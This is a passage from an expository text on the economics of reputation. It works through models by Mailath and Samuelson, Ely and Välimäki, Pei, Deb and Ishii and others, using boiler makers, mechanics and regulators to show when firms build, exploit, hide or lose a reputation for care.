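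Such a maker is careless from the first day. Mailath and Samuelson prove this for the case in which a good result and a bad one exactly cancel out, so that customers' possible beliefs form a ladder and each result moves the maker one rung up or down. If a competent maker is careless on some rung, it behaves just like an inept one there. Customers then learn nothing more, and the price stays at its lowest level for good. The maker will therefore take care on one rung only if it would also take care on the next rung up, since otherwise a good result would lead to the lowest price. By the same reasoning, it would have to take care on every higher rung, including those where customers are so sure of its competence that care is not worthwhile. This is a contradiction, so the maker never takes care on any rung. Mailath and Samuelson's 2001 paper shows that the problem also arises outside this simple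 case.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, compares this with Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of managers' careers. In that model, output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and neither the manager nor the employers know the manager's talent. If employers are initially as unsure about talent as they are about one year's luck, an extra unit of effort in the first year raises the next year's wage by half a unit. In the tenth year, the same effort raises the next year's wage by only an eleventh of a unit. Effort fades as employers learn, but it doesn't collapse at the start, because a talented manager is worth more than an untalented one even when neither tries. A competent boiler maker that takes no care, however, is worth no more than an inept one, so a reputation for competence loses its value as soon as competent makers stop taking care.

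A continuing risk that the maker has become inept restores the incentive to take care. Suppose the managers change unseen once every 20 years on average, and half of all new managers are competent. The maker's reputation then cannot rise above about 97%, however long its run of good results. At 97%, a bad result would still cut the price from £878 to £744, and the next year's gain from care is worth £85. At the lowest reputation, about 3% after a long run of bad results, the gain is £47. Care that costs £40 is therefore worthwhile at every reputation the maker can have, and there is an equilibrium in which competent managers always take care.

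Mailath and Samuelson call it seemingly paradoxical that a firm can benefit when its customers constantly fear it might "go bad". This could happen through a change of owner, the loss of a key employee or a disruption in the supply of parts. Because customers can't see these changes, they keep fearing that the managers are inept, just as unseen changes in the previous section kept them hoping that the managers were committed to care. As before, the changes must not be too frequent.

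All of this depends on restricting attention to Markov strategies, in which conduct depends only on customers' current belief about the firm. Without the restriction, customers could punish a bad result by paying only £200 for a fixed number of periods. If care is cheap enough, that threat would sustain care in equilibrium even when everyone knows the maker is competent. Mailath and Samuelson defend the restriction by pointing to markets with many customers who each see only their own purchase. The owner of a broken boiler doesn't know whether the maker was careless or how other boilers have performed, and has no easy way to organise a collective punishment. This defence seems reasonable for boilers but less so for products whose failures are reported in the news. Even under the restriction, permanent carelessness remains an equilibrium, with a price of £200 whatever the firm's record.

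### Who buys a good name

If a firm's managers can change without customers noticing, its name can also be sold without their noticing. In Kreps's account of corporate culture, the chance to sell a good name gives each owner a reason to look after it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, asks who would buy it. In this model, the name is a firm's only asset, firms differ in quality, and customers cannot see changes of ownership. Names are always worth trading, but there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. A bad firm has a particular reason to buy a good name because, unlike a good firm, it cannot build one itself.

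Mailath and Samuelson find a similar pattern. Competent newcomers tend to buy average names and build them up, while inept newcomers buy either low names or high ones, and run the high ones down. An average name may suit a competent buyer because good results raise the price most when customers are unsure, as in the table above.

With the numbers above, an inept buyer of the best possible name could sell its first boiler for £878. If all its boilers were faulty, it would get £744 for the second, £419 for the third and £253 for the fourth. Over those years it would take in far more than the £200 a boiler that customers would pay if they knew it was inept. A famous name is therefore weaker evidence of care when customers cannot tell whether it has recently been sold, and the names with the best records are among those a careless buyer most wants.

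### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) let a firm invest in its quality, whereas in the models so far its competence was a matter of luck. They define the firm's reputation as the market's belief about its quality. For a boiler maker, quality might be the condition of its tools and the skill of its welders, which last for years. At random moments, such as when a welding team retires, quality is redrawn as high or low, and it is more likely to be high the more the firm is investing at that moment. Customers see neither the investment nor the quality, and they pay a price proportional to the probability that quality is high.

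The firm invests if the rate at which such changes arrive, multiplied by the value of high quality to the firm, exceeds the cost of investing. Its current quality doesn't affect this decision because, as Wolitzky explains, today's investment matters only if quality is about to change, and then the old quality is already obsolete.

The value of high quality depends on how customers learn about it. They may learn from breakthroughs, which only a high-quality product can have. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a drug that usually has no visible effect but, if it is good, occasionally has a dramatic one. Or they may learn from breakdowns, which only a low-quality product can have. A breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to 100%, and a breakdown lowers it to zero. A firm with a reputation of 90% therefore has 10 points to gain from a breakthrough and 90 to lose from a breakdown. At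 a reputation of 20%, it has 80 points to gain and 20 to lose.

When customers learn from breakthroughs, the firm's incentive to invest is strongest when its reputation is low. If it ever invests, it does so whenever its reputation is below some cutoff, however poor, and stops above it. Its reputation jumps after each breakthrough and then sinks, as customers allow for the chance that quality has changed, until the firm starts investing again. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics*, firms close down if they go too long without a breakthrough, so investment instead first rises and then falls with the time since the last one.

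When breakdowns reveal low quality, the incentive to invest is strongest when the firm's reputation is high. In the typical equilibrium, the firm invests above a cutoff and does not invest below it. A high-quality firm above the cutoff keeps its quality by investing and never has a breakdown, so customers grow more certain that its quality is high. A firm that has a breakdown stops investing for good. Its customers now know that its quality is low and expect no investment, so they attribute each further year without a breakdown to luck. Since they would not reward improvement, the firm does not invest, as they expected.

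Accidents are breakdowns in this sense. If customers judge a boiler maker mainly by whether its boilers explode, a maker with a spotless reputation has the most to lose, and one whose boilers have already exploded may have little reason to improve. This is almost the reverse of the market with inept firms, where customers' near-certainty about a firm's type weakened its incentive to take care. One bad result in that market lowered a reputation of 99% to 93%, whereas a breakdown lowers it to zero because high-quality products never have one. Real accidents are seldom so conclusive, since someone can install a sound boiler badly. The more often safe makers also have accidents, the less a single accident damages a strong reputation, and the more the market resembles the one with inept firms.

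If investment is cheap enough, there can also be an equilibrium in which the firm always invests, even after a conclusive accident has disgraced it. Its customers expect it to start repairing its quality after an accident, so their confidence gradually returns, which makes the repair worth paying for. For some costs, a range of cutoffs is possible, and the model does not determine which one customers and firms will settle on. A regulator that wanted a disgraced maker to improve might do better by introducing a test that only safe boilers can pass, which would work like a breakthrough, than by relying on the absence of accidents.

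### When the right action looks bad

In these models, whatever a firm does to look better also benefits its customers, but this isn't always true. Mailath and Samuelson (1998), in *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be*, noted that a competent firm may choose an inefficient level of effort to distinguish itself from an inept one. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, construct a case in which the wish to look good destroys all the value in a market.

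Their expert is a car mechanic who serves a new motorist in each period. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the motorist a payoff of u and the wrong one gives −w, where w > u > 0. Motorists who stay away get 0. A good mechanic receives the same payoffs as the motorist, so the two have no conflict of interest. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

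If everyone knows that the mechanic is good, honest repairs are an equilibrium and both sides get u in every period. Now suppose motorists think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad, and let u be 1 and w be 2. An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half of all cars and a bad one replaces it in every car, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Eight replacements in a row would raise the probability from 1% to 72%, and motorists stop hiring when it exceeds two thirds, even if they expect a good mechanic to be honest. The chance that eight successive cars all need new engines is 1 in 256, so the danger seems remote.

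Consider a good mechanic who has just replaced seven engines in a row and whose next car needs a new one too. Replacing it earns u today and nothing afterwards, because no motorist will come again. Doing a useless tune-up costs w today but proves that the mechanic is not the bad type. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, the tune-up brings u in every later period. It is the better choice if

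−(1 − δ)w + δu > (1 − δ)u,

which means that δ must exceed (u + w)/(2u + w), or 3/4 in the example.

The eighth motorist can work out that a good mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either way the repair is right half the time, which gives the motorist an average of (u − w)/2, or −0.5. The eighth motorist therefore stays away, so seven replacements end the mechanic's career. But then a good mechanic who has replaced six engines will refuse to replace a seventh, and the seventh motorist stays away as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, although every motorist is 99% sure that the mechanic wants what they want.

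The general proof uses the same idea. Wolitzky takes the highest probability of a bad mechanic at which anyone would ever hire. Just below this cutoff, one more engine replacement would push the probability above it, and no one would hire the mechanic again. A patient good mechanic therefore will not replace an engine, so motorists will not hire at these probabilities, which contradicts the definition of the cutoff. If motorists do not always hire a mechanic they know to be good, some equilibria give the mechanic occasional work, but the good mechanic's payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

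In Levine and Fudenberg's theorem, a slight doubt about the developer's type guaranteed a patient developer a high payoff, but here it leaves a patient expert with almost nothing. Wolitzky attributes the difference to the kind of effort that sets the good type apart. A competent boiler maker shows that it is not inept by taking more care, which its customers like. A good mechanic can show good faith only by refusing to replace an engine, even though replacing it is sometimes the right repair. Stephen Morris had found a related effect in a model of advisers in 2001. An adviser who shares the client's interests but cares mainly about being trusted later gives uninformative advice, because useful advice would sometimes sound like that of a biased adviser.

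### How general the problem is

Markets for mechanics exist, so some assumption in the model must often fail. *When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the conditions behind the result. Clients must be free to stay away, and they must learn nothing more about the expert while they do. Every action that would attract them must risk producing a signal that a bad type produces more often, and the expert must have some other action that makes this signal less likely. Losing all its clients must also be the worst outcome for the expert, because the threat of a worse one might keep the expert honest.

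These conditions exclude many ordinary products. Ely and colleagues prove that the problem cannot arise in a simple market where clients choose only whether to take part, there are two possible results, and clients' payoffs depend only on the result. In such a market, the bad signal is the result clients dislike, so an expert who makes it rarer also serves them better. The problem can arise when the public signal differs from what clients care about. For example, the public may see that a mechanic replaced an engine, while clients care about whether that was the right repair.

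Good ratings can also be a bad signal. In another of their examples, students see a teacher's past evaluations and take the course only if they expect good teaching. A bad teacher teaches poorly but manipulates the evaluations so that they are always good. An honest teacher's evaluations are usually good but sometimes poor, so a perfect record suggests manipulation. A patient honest teacher is then tempted to teach worse to get a few poor evaluations, and students who foresee this don't take the course.

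The mechanic's market fails even if later motorists get imperfect information about how well each repair worked. If they could see the diagnosis itself, a justified engine replacement would no longer count against the mechanic and the problem would disappear. For a given δ, the result also weakens as clients come closer to observing the expert's conduct perfectly, so it is most worrying where clients see little and the expert is very patient.

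Ely and colleagues also add an honest type, which always makes the right repair. If motorists give this type a probability above (w − u)/(w + u), or one third in the example, they hire the mechanic whatever they expect a normal one to do. A normal mechanic can then use one tune-up to show that they are not the bad type, and a patient one earns nearly u. But for any fixed ratio of the honest type's probability to the bad type's, however high, the market fails once both types are rare enough and the mechanic is patient enough. The always-careful type helped the developer a great deal in the product-choice game, but its counterpart helps little here because the mechanic is still tempted to avoid looking bad.

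### A warning that a developer would rather not give

A safety warning can put a developer in the mechanic's position. Suppose a boiler maker examines its returned parts every year and finds a dangerous fault one year in ten. A good maker wants to warn customers when it finds a fault and not otherwise. Customers think there is a 1% chance that the maker issues a warning every year whatever it finds, perhaps to sell replacement parts or to protect itself against lawsuits. They see the warnings but cannot check them.

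Suppose a customer's payoff is 1 when the maker does the right thing, −1 after a needless warning, −20 after a hidden fault and 0 from not buying, and that the good maker shares these payoffs. Because an honest maker seldom has to warn anyone, each warning multiplies the odds of the bad type by ten. Two warnings in a row raise the probability of the bad type from 1% to 50%, and a third raises it to 91%, well above the 56% at which customers stop buying. A good maker that has issued two warnings and then finds a third fault will hide it if δ is above 21/22, or about 0.955. Customers who expect this leave after the second warning because they expect to lose by buying, since a maker that is always silent gives them an average of −1.1. The maker then has a reason to hide the second fault, and by the same reasoning the first, so it sells nothing even though it would have been willing to be honest.

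The rarer genuine faults are, the more each warning hurts a developer's reputation, so the temptation to withhold one can be strongest for developers whose products are usually safe. Something similar could happen if customers instead feared a careless developer with many real faults to report. They might take a warning as a sign of carelessness, which would give a careful developer with one fault a reason to keep quiet about it.

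Some evidence suggests that experts lose business when they deliver bad news. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines vehicle emission inspections in California, where drivers choose which firm tests their car. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed, and a firm's failure rate across all its customers also affected demand. Inspectors therefore have a commercial reason to pass cars that should fail. The market has not unravelled, though, and many drivers probably wanted a pass more than an accurate result, so the inspector's problem differs from the mechanic's.

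The conditions that Ely and colleagues identify also suggest ways to protect honest warnings. If an outside inspector examined the same parts and published its findings, customers could tell a justified warning from a needless one. A maker could also make a visible sacrifice that the bad type would not make. Ely and colleagues show that a mechanic can establish good faith by giving motorists enough money to bring them in regardless of the repair, and a large enough discount on boilers might do the same. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run objectives. A customer who buys one boiler has no reason to risk a bad purchase to find out whether a maker is honest, but a regulator or a large landlord that will deal with the maker for decades may well accept that risk.

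## What the audience can observe and how it can respond

The payoff guarantee for a patient developer assumes that customers see what the developer does even when they don't buy, have its whole record, know how to interpret that record, and don't look beyond a single purchase. Real audiences often don't meet at least one of these assumptions.

### When only reliance produces a record

In the product-choice game, a wary customer still buys the basic boiler, so the developer can show care every year. But in Mailath and Samuelson's purchase game, a wary customer might buy nothing. The customer first decides whether to buy, and the developer then decides whether to take care. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

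| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Care** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Carelessness** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the developer is always careful, and expect a normal developer to be careless. Buying then gives a customer an average payoff of 0.01 − 0.99, or −0.98, so the first customer stays away. Later customers know no more than the first did, so they stay away too. An always-careful developer therefore never gets the chance to prove that it is careful, and a normal developer earns 0 however patient it is.

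The argument that limited the number of doubtful periods fails here because it required doubting customers to be surprised when they saw the developer take care. Customers who don't buy correctly expect to see nothing in every period, so they are never surprised and their doubts can last forever.

Mailath and Samuelson note that an equilibrium without sales exists even when the developer's plans must make sense after an unexpected purchase. A normal developer might have reason to take care if somebody did buy, in order to impress later customers, but the equilibrium only requires customers to think that care would be no more likely than carelessness. The mechanic's market in the previous section also failed partly because motorists who stayed away learned nothing, but unlike this failure, that one required a bad type.

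The developer might get started by paying customers slightly more than 1 to buy whenever they would otherwise refuse. They would then buy regardless of what they expected, and the earlier limit of six doubtful periods would apply again. A careful developer would roughly break even in those periods and earn 1 in all others, so it could secure about δ⁶, or 0.74 at δ = 0.95. This works only if an always-careful developer would make the same offer, since otherwise the offer would reveal that the developer was the normal type. A public test of unsold boilers could also create a record without asking any customer to take the risk.

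### Short records

In other models, customers can always see the developer's recent conduct but nothing earlier. In a simple case that Mailath and Samuelson adapt from a 2011 paper by Qingmin Liu, each customer sees only the previous period. Customers start out believing there is at least a 50% chance that the developer is the always-careful type. That is much higher than these models usually assume, and Liu's general model does not require it.

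In one equilibrium, a normal developer is careless whenever it took care in the previous period, because the customer sees a clean record and relies fully. After a lapse, it takes care with probability one half, and customers rely fully with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), or about 47% at δ = 0.95. Even though the developer takes care in only a third of periods, its payoff is 2 when its record is clean and about 1.95 just after a lapse. Its customers' average payoff is 1, no more than they would get by holding back from a developer they knew to be careless.

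This can go on forever because the evidence of each lapse disappears after one period. In the theorem on fading reputations, evidence kept accumulating, so customers eventually learned a normal developer's type.

Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study longer records. Suppose each customer sees the last five years. A normal developer with five careful years behind it is careless in the sixth. Anyone who sees that lapse knows that the developer is not committed to care, yet customers rely on the developer more and more as the lapse gets older, because it has a reason to rebuild its record. After five careful years in a row, the next customer will be unable to tell its record from a committed developer's. The developer sometimes lapses again before then and has to start over.

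Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. Customers who can still see the lapse help inflate the bubble, and the first customer who can't see the lapse bears the loss. Their model gives a reason why trust would grow gradually, which was hard to explain with models in which everyone knows the developer's motives.

The developer earns a high payoff from the cycle. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2022) restates the result that a patient developer with a long enough record of K periods can secure almost the payoff from rebuilding for K periods and then earning its Stackelberg payoff forever. With payoffs like those in the product-choice table, that is about 2δᴷ, or 1.81 for ten periods at δ = 0.99. The guarantee holds after every history, not just in the first period.

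Liu and Skrzypacz assume that care costs the developer more when customers rely fully. Pei considers the opposite case, in which care costs more when customers rely less, and assumes that customers see only the previous period. Customers rely less after a lapse, so care costs more when rebuilding a clean record than when keeping one. If rebuilding is worthwhile, keeping the record clean is too, so the developer never gains by lapsing and then rebuilding. In the product-choice table, care costs 1 however much customers rely, which puts it on the boundary between the two cases. The normal developer in the one-period example was indifferent about lapsing.

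#### Why a longer memory can weaken punishment

A record may also leave out the order of events. Suppose a customer sees how many times a boiler maker lapsed in the last K years, but not when, and doesn't know how old the firm is. If care costs less under full reliance, a patient maker can secure a payoff of nearly 2 with a record of any length, even one year. But customers can count on getting care nearly all the time only if the record is short enough.

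Suppose the record covers three years and the maker lapses every third year. Every customer sees exactly one lapse but can't tell how recent it was, so they put the chance that the maker is taking care at two thirds, which is enough for them to rely on it fully. Customers would hold back if they saw two lapses, so the maker never lapses early. It earns 3 in the year it lapses and 2 in each of the other two, an average of 2.33. Customers average 2, instead of the 3 they would get if the maker always took care.

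A longer record lets more customers see each lapse, but each customer has less reason to punish the maker for it, because a maker with one lapse in many years may still be very likely to take care now. This pattern is impossible with a one-year record, since a maker whose record always showed a lapse would always be careless. The safe record length depends on how demanding customers are. If they fully relied on the maker only when the chance of care was above 90%, they would have no reason to overlook one lapse in a record of ten years or less.

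#### Seeing what other customers do

Customers often know what the previous customer chose as well as something about the developer's recent conduct. Pei shows that this extra information can remove the guarantee. If the always-careful type is improbable enough, there is an equilibrium in which even a very patient developer earns no more than it could by always being careless, a payoff of 1 in the product-choice game.

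In this equilibrium, the first customer holds back, and each later one almost always copies the customer before. Customers therefore keep holding back for a long time, even if the developer takes care every year. Holding back is reasonable because, after a careful year in which the customer held back, a normal developer is careless often enough to keep the overall chance of care at one half. Customers also never become confident that the developer is committed, because the record they see is short.

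Greater patience doesn't solve the developer's problem, because in the equilibrium that Pei constructs, a more patient developer has to wait longer for customers to trust it. Customers do eventually trust a developer that always takes care. If they see the last nine years of its conduct and every earlier customer's choice, it averages at least 1.8 over the very long run, when early and late years count equally. If later years are discounted, the wait can cancel the whole benefit.

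Pei finds that customers' own evidence about the current product can restore the guarantee only if it is occasionally almost conclusive. If the evidence is always weak, the bad equilibrium remains. A buyer who can sometimes test a boiler thoroughly before paying does not need to copy the previous buyer.

An intermediary can also help preserve a firm's reputation by limiting what customers see. Mailath and Samuelson describe a 2011 model by Mehmet Ekmekci in which a ratings agency sees all of a firm's noisy results but publishes only the firm's current rating, chosen from a short list. In one equilibrium, a patient firm's payoff stays close to the Stackelberg payoff after every history. Customers hold back for a while after a low rating, and the prospect of a low rating keeps the firm careful the rest of the time. The firm's reputation doesn't fade because customers never see enough to work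 out its type.

### Records that someone can edit

In these models the developer has no control over what drops out of its record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) gives one type of developer that control. The motivating example is an online seller that bribes customers to delete bad reviews or threatens to sue them for defamation. An honest type always takes care and never erases anything. An opportunist chooses whether to take care and can erase each period's conduct at a cost c, which is lower than the cost of care. Customers see what remains in the record, but not how much is missing or how old the developer is.

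If customers knew the developer was an opportunist, it would never take care, because it would do better by being careless and erasing the bad signals. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds that editing also constrains long-lived players whose motives are known. A player who can easily remove a bad signal can't be much worse off for having received it, so the threat of one is a weak deterrent.

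Because a developer might be honest, customers rely more on one with a longer clean file. This gives even an opportunist a reason to take care, since each careful period lengthens its file. Once the file is long enough, customers rely on the opportunist fully, and it can be careless and erase the evidence every time. With the product-choice payoffs, that earns it 3 − c per period, more than the 2 it would get by always taking care. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* also shows that the opportunist becomes less likely to take care as its file grows, and more inclined to erase lapses because it has more to lose.

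Pei proves that patient opportunists do not prosper if developers live long enough. Their payoff from the start of the game is close to 1, even if customers think opportunists are rare.

Two effects of erasure combine to produce this result. The first limits how long an opportunist will keep adding to its file. It can always keep its file the same length by being careless and erasing the lapse, so it takes care only if a longer file raises its future payoff by at least (1 − δ)(1 − c)/δ. With δ = 0.95 and c = 0.5, that is about 0.026 for each careful period. Its payoff can rise by at most 1.5, from 1 to 2.5, so it will add at most 57 periods to its file.

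The second effect makes customers suspicious of short files. Suppose 90% of new developers are honest and developers last 10,000 periods on average. At any time, only about 0.6% of the honest developers are young enough to have fewer than 57 periods on file. If all the opportunists kept clean files, their files would always stay this short, and about 95% of the developers with such short files would be opportunists. Each opportunist would take care at most 57 times in its life and be careless nearly all the time, so customers would not rely on developers with short files.

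Many opportunists must then reveal their type early, by leaving a lapse on file, so that developers whose files are still clean look more trustworthy. An opportunist that has revealed its type earns 1 from then on. It would not accept this if keeping a clean file were worth much more, so a clean file at the start can't be worth much more than 1.

A developer's expected life therefore matters separately from its patience. In earlier models, a chance of closing each year had the same effect as a lower δ. Here, a longer expected life makes a new developer harder to distinguish from an old one that has erased its past.

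Customers do almost as well as if they knew each developer's type. Developers bear the burden, including those that would keep a promise never to erase anything, because customers who doubt the promise even slightly will still want to see a long file.

#### Deletion by rule

Erasing records can help when an outside body applies the same rule to everyone. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) studies sellers whose quality changes by chance and an intermediary that decides how long to keep customers' feedback. When average quality is low, keeping all records forever eventually destroys the market.

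Suppose every boiler costs £600 to make, and a good one is worth £1,000 to a customer and a bad one nothing. Half of all makers are good at any time. A maker that sells a bad boiler may later improve, but customers' estimate of the chance that it is good rises only towards 50%, and the estimate must reach 60% for the maker to cover its costs. It therefore never sells again, and customers never find out whether it has improved. Every maker turns bad at some point, so in the long run nobody sells anything.

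Suppose the intermediary keeps reports of bad boilers for ten years and doesn't record good ones. If each maker's quality is redrawn once in ten years on average, and makers with empty files sell about one boiler a year, in the long run about 88% of makers with empty files are good. Boilers from makers with empty files sell for about £880. This group is mostly good because bad reports stay on file for a long time and good boilers leave a maker's file empty. That encourages customers to try makers they know nothing about.

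In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model, no one is tempted to be careless, although they report similar results in an extension with costly effort. Their case for deletion also depends on how records are chosen. An opportunist in Pei's model gains by choosing which of its own lapses disappear, but a fixed ten-year limit would not allow that choice.

### When customers don't know what the signals mean

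A customer may have a complete record and still be unsure what it shows. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) begins with firms that want a reputation for environmentally friendly products. Some "eco-friendly" labels have strict standards and others are fake. The firm knows which kind it has, but customers often can't tell.

Suppose a maker receives a genuine label in 60% of the years when it takes care and 20% of the years when it doesn't, while it would receive a fake label in 60% of years whatever it does. Customers think there is a 1% chance that the maker is always careful and a 50% chance that its label is genuine. They expect a normal maker to be careless.

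If a maker with a genuine label takes care for decades, it gets the label in about 60% of years, and customers learn to predict this rate correctly. But a careless maker with a fake label would have the same record. The evidence rules out only a careless maker with a genuine label, so the probability of the always-careful type can never rise above about 2%. Customers therefore keep holding back, and a normal maker, however patient, has no reason to take care. In Deb and Ishii's own example, too, good conduct in one state of the world produces the same signals as bad conduct in another.

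This differs from the failure that Vong found, in which customers were certain of a slightly wrong rate of good results. Vong also shows that uncertainty about the signals does no harm in that model if customers do not rule out the truth. This is because customers there care only about the signal itself. Someone who only wants a boiler that heats the house can rely on a maker whose boilers consistently do so, whatever the reason. But a label is valuable only as evidence of something the customer cannot see, so predicting it correctly is not enough.

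Deb and Ishii ask what would restore the guarantee. Suppose the maker can pay for a public audit that shows whether the label is genuine. This option alone changes nothing if the only committed type customers consider is one that takes care every year and never pays for an audit. A maker that pays then reveals itself as normal, and customers expect it to be careless. The bad equilibrium disappears if customers also think the maker might be a type that pays for the audit first and then always takes care, because a patient normal maker can imitate that type.

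When no single action settles the question, the committed types must be more elaborate. Deb and Ishii's types alternate between showing customers what the signals mean and taking the action they want to be known for. The second phase gets longer each time, but they always return to the first. Types that teach only at the start are generally not enough, because customers' confidence in the signals may fall again later. Teaching can also look strange, as in the label example without an audit, where a maker can show that its label is genuine only by being careless for a while and losing it. One of Deb and Ishii's examples has the same feature.

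It seems reasonable for customers to consider the possibility that a maker gets an audit and then behaves well. They are much less likely to consider the possibility that a maker periodically fails its own tests to teach them, so the general theorem is less reassuring than the simple case with an audit.

Customers may also see the developer's actions without seeing the information behind them. A boiler maker's recall record shows how often it recalled a batch, but not whether it recalled the right ones. If one batch in ten is faulty, a maker that recalls every tenth batch at random can have the same record as one that recalls only faulty batches. Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, show that a long-lived player can develop a reputation for how often it takes each action, but not necessarily for taking it at the right times. The player can still secure its Stackelberg payoff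 under some conditions. The main one is, roughly, that it prefers its Stackelberg strategy to any other strategy that produces the same action frequencies. A maker that saves on compensation by recalling faulty batches might meet this condition, because if it must recall one batch in ten, it prefers to recall the faulty ones.

### An audience with a future

A regulator that expects to deal with a developer for decades has to consider how its own choices will affect the developer's later conduct. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with an example adapted from a 1993 paper by Klaus Schmidt. In the version below, a regulator can rely on the developer, inspect it closely or withdraw its cooperation. The developer's payoff is again listed first.

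| | Rely | Inspect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Care** | 10, 10 | −7, 9 | 0, 0 |
| **Carelessness** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The developer would most like to commit to care, because the regulator's best response to care is to rely, which gives each side a payoff of 10. The regulator believes the developer is normal with probability 0.8, always careful with probability 0.1, and a punishing type with probability 0.1. The punishing type takes care until the regulator departs from the expected pattern, and is careless forever after that.

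Suppose the regulator is expected to rely on the developer one year and inspect it the next. All three types take care every year. A normal developer does so because a lapse would reveal its type. It would then always be careless, the regulator would withdraw, and the developer would earn 1 a year. If it is patient, it averages about 1.5 a year by taking care.

The regulator averages about 9.5 a year. If it relied in a year when it was supposed to inspect, a normal or always-careful developer would keep taking care, and the regulator could get 10 every year from then on. A punishing developer would become careless, leaving the regulator with at most 1 a year. The regulator's expected average after relying would therefore be at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1, or 9.1, so a patient regulator keeps inspecting. With these payoffs, a probability of about 5.6% for the punishing type would be enough to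 deter it.

The regulator is certain that the developer will take care next year, but it still does not play its best response to care. It is unsure what the developer would do after the regulator relaxed, and the record contains no evidence about that because all three types behave identically while the regulator keeps to the pattern. Even a thousand careful years would leave the probability of the punishing type at 10%.

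A regulator thinking of skipping a visit would see little difference between a punishing type, which may sound perverse, and a firm whose staff keep up their standards only because they expect an inspector.

#### When the guarantee survives

Schmidt found a class of games in which fear of punishment cannot have this effect. In these games, the action the developer would most like to commit to holds the audience to its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the developer can force on it. The audience therefore has nothing to fear from responding in its own best interest. Mailath and Samuelson show that a developer that is patient enough relative to the audience can then secure nearly its Stackelberg payoff. The chain store game is an example, because a competitor facing certain price wars stays out and earns 0, which is its minmax payoff.

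The product-choice game isn't in this class because a regulator that relies on a careful developer gets 3, well above its minmax payoff of 1, and so could do worse. A weaker bound covers such games, but here it guarantees the developer only 0, less than it could earn by never taking care. The value of a reputation for toughness against a long-lived rival is therefore easier to guarantee than the value of a reputation for care with a long-lived regulator.

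Other results restore the guarantee by assuming a different committed type. Mailath and Samuelson describe a type, from a 1997 paper by Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas, that takes care but punishes the audience for failing to rely, with each punishment longer than the last. A patient regulator that thinks such a type is possible will eventually learn to rely, provided the developer is even more patient. Types with more complicated demands can secure even more for the developer. In the product-choice game, its guaranteed payoff could approach 2.67, while the regulator would get barely more than the 1 it would get by never relying on a careless developer. Mailath and Samuelson advise caution about results that need such complicated types. These results also require the developer to be more patient than the regulator, but a public agency may well expect to outlast the firms it regulates.

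Noise can help in a different way. Marco Celentani and colleagues showed in 1996 that the problem eases when the developer sees the audience's choices imperfectly and the audience can learn the developer's conduct from the signals it receives. The developer will sometimes think the regulator has broken the pattern when it hasn't, and a punishing type will then become careless. The regulator therefore sees how the developer behaves in situations that would never arise under perfect monitoring. If nothing bad happens, it has less reason to fear relying on the developer.

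## Safe conduct at low stakes and conduct at high stakes

In most of the models so far, carelessness saves the developer the same amount every year, but in practice the savings vary. A boiler maker saves a little by skipping an inspection in an ordinary year, and a great deal by keeping quiet when it finds that a whole factory's output needs rebuilding.

In the product-choice game with perfect monitoring, suppose again that a lapse permanently ends full reliance, so the developer loses 1 in every later year. The present value of that loss is δ/(1 − δ), which is 19 at δ = 0.95. The developer therefore resists the usual saving of 1, and would resist a saving of 10, but lapses for a saving of 25. At δ = 0.99, the threshold for lapsing rises from 19 to 99.

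Suppose the saving is 1 for fifty years, the developer takes care throughout, and customers initially give the always-careful type a probability of 2%. A patient normal developer would have done the same, so the probability stays at 2%. If a saving of 25 then arises without warning, the chance that the developer takes care is also 2%, and another fifty years at low stakes would not have changed it.

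The same record would be much stronger evidence if a normal developer had been likely to lapse. With a 10% chance of lapsing each year, a normal developer would go fifty years without a lapse only about one time in 194, and the clean record would raise the probability of the always-careful type from 2% to about 80%. A single clean year would raise it by about as much if a normal developer would have lapsed that year 199 times out of 200.

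Customers may also have more to lose when the stakes rise. If relying fully on a careless developer gives them a payoff of −20 instead of 0, they will rely fully only if they think the developer is more than about 95% likely to take care, up from 50%.

If everyone knows in advance that the saving of 25 will come in year 51, that year works for a normal developer like the known last period in the earlier worked example. Careful conduct therefore reveals nothing about the developer's type in the first 45 years, but a good deal in the next five.

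The timing differs again when the audience sees only a noisy signal of effort. *Dynamic Noisy Signaling* (Heinsalu, 2018) finds that if the return to a good reputation rises and then falls, effort climbs slowly, peaks before the return does, and drops quickly. A boiler maker hoping for a large public contract might therefore be most careful some time before the decision.

### An enemy who tells the truth

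*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can build credibility in the same way, and Sobel describes when it benefits the enemy to use that credibility to deceive. In the Second World War, the Germans took over radio transmitters of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and at first kept sending Moscow some accurate reports, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one when it mattered.

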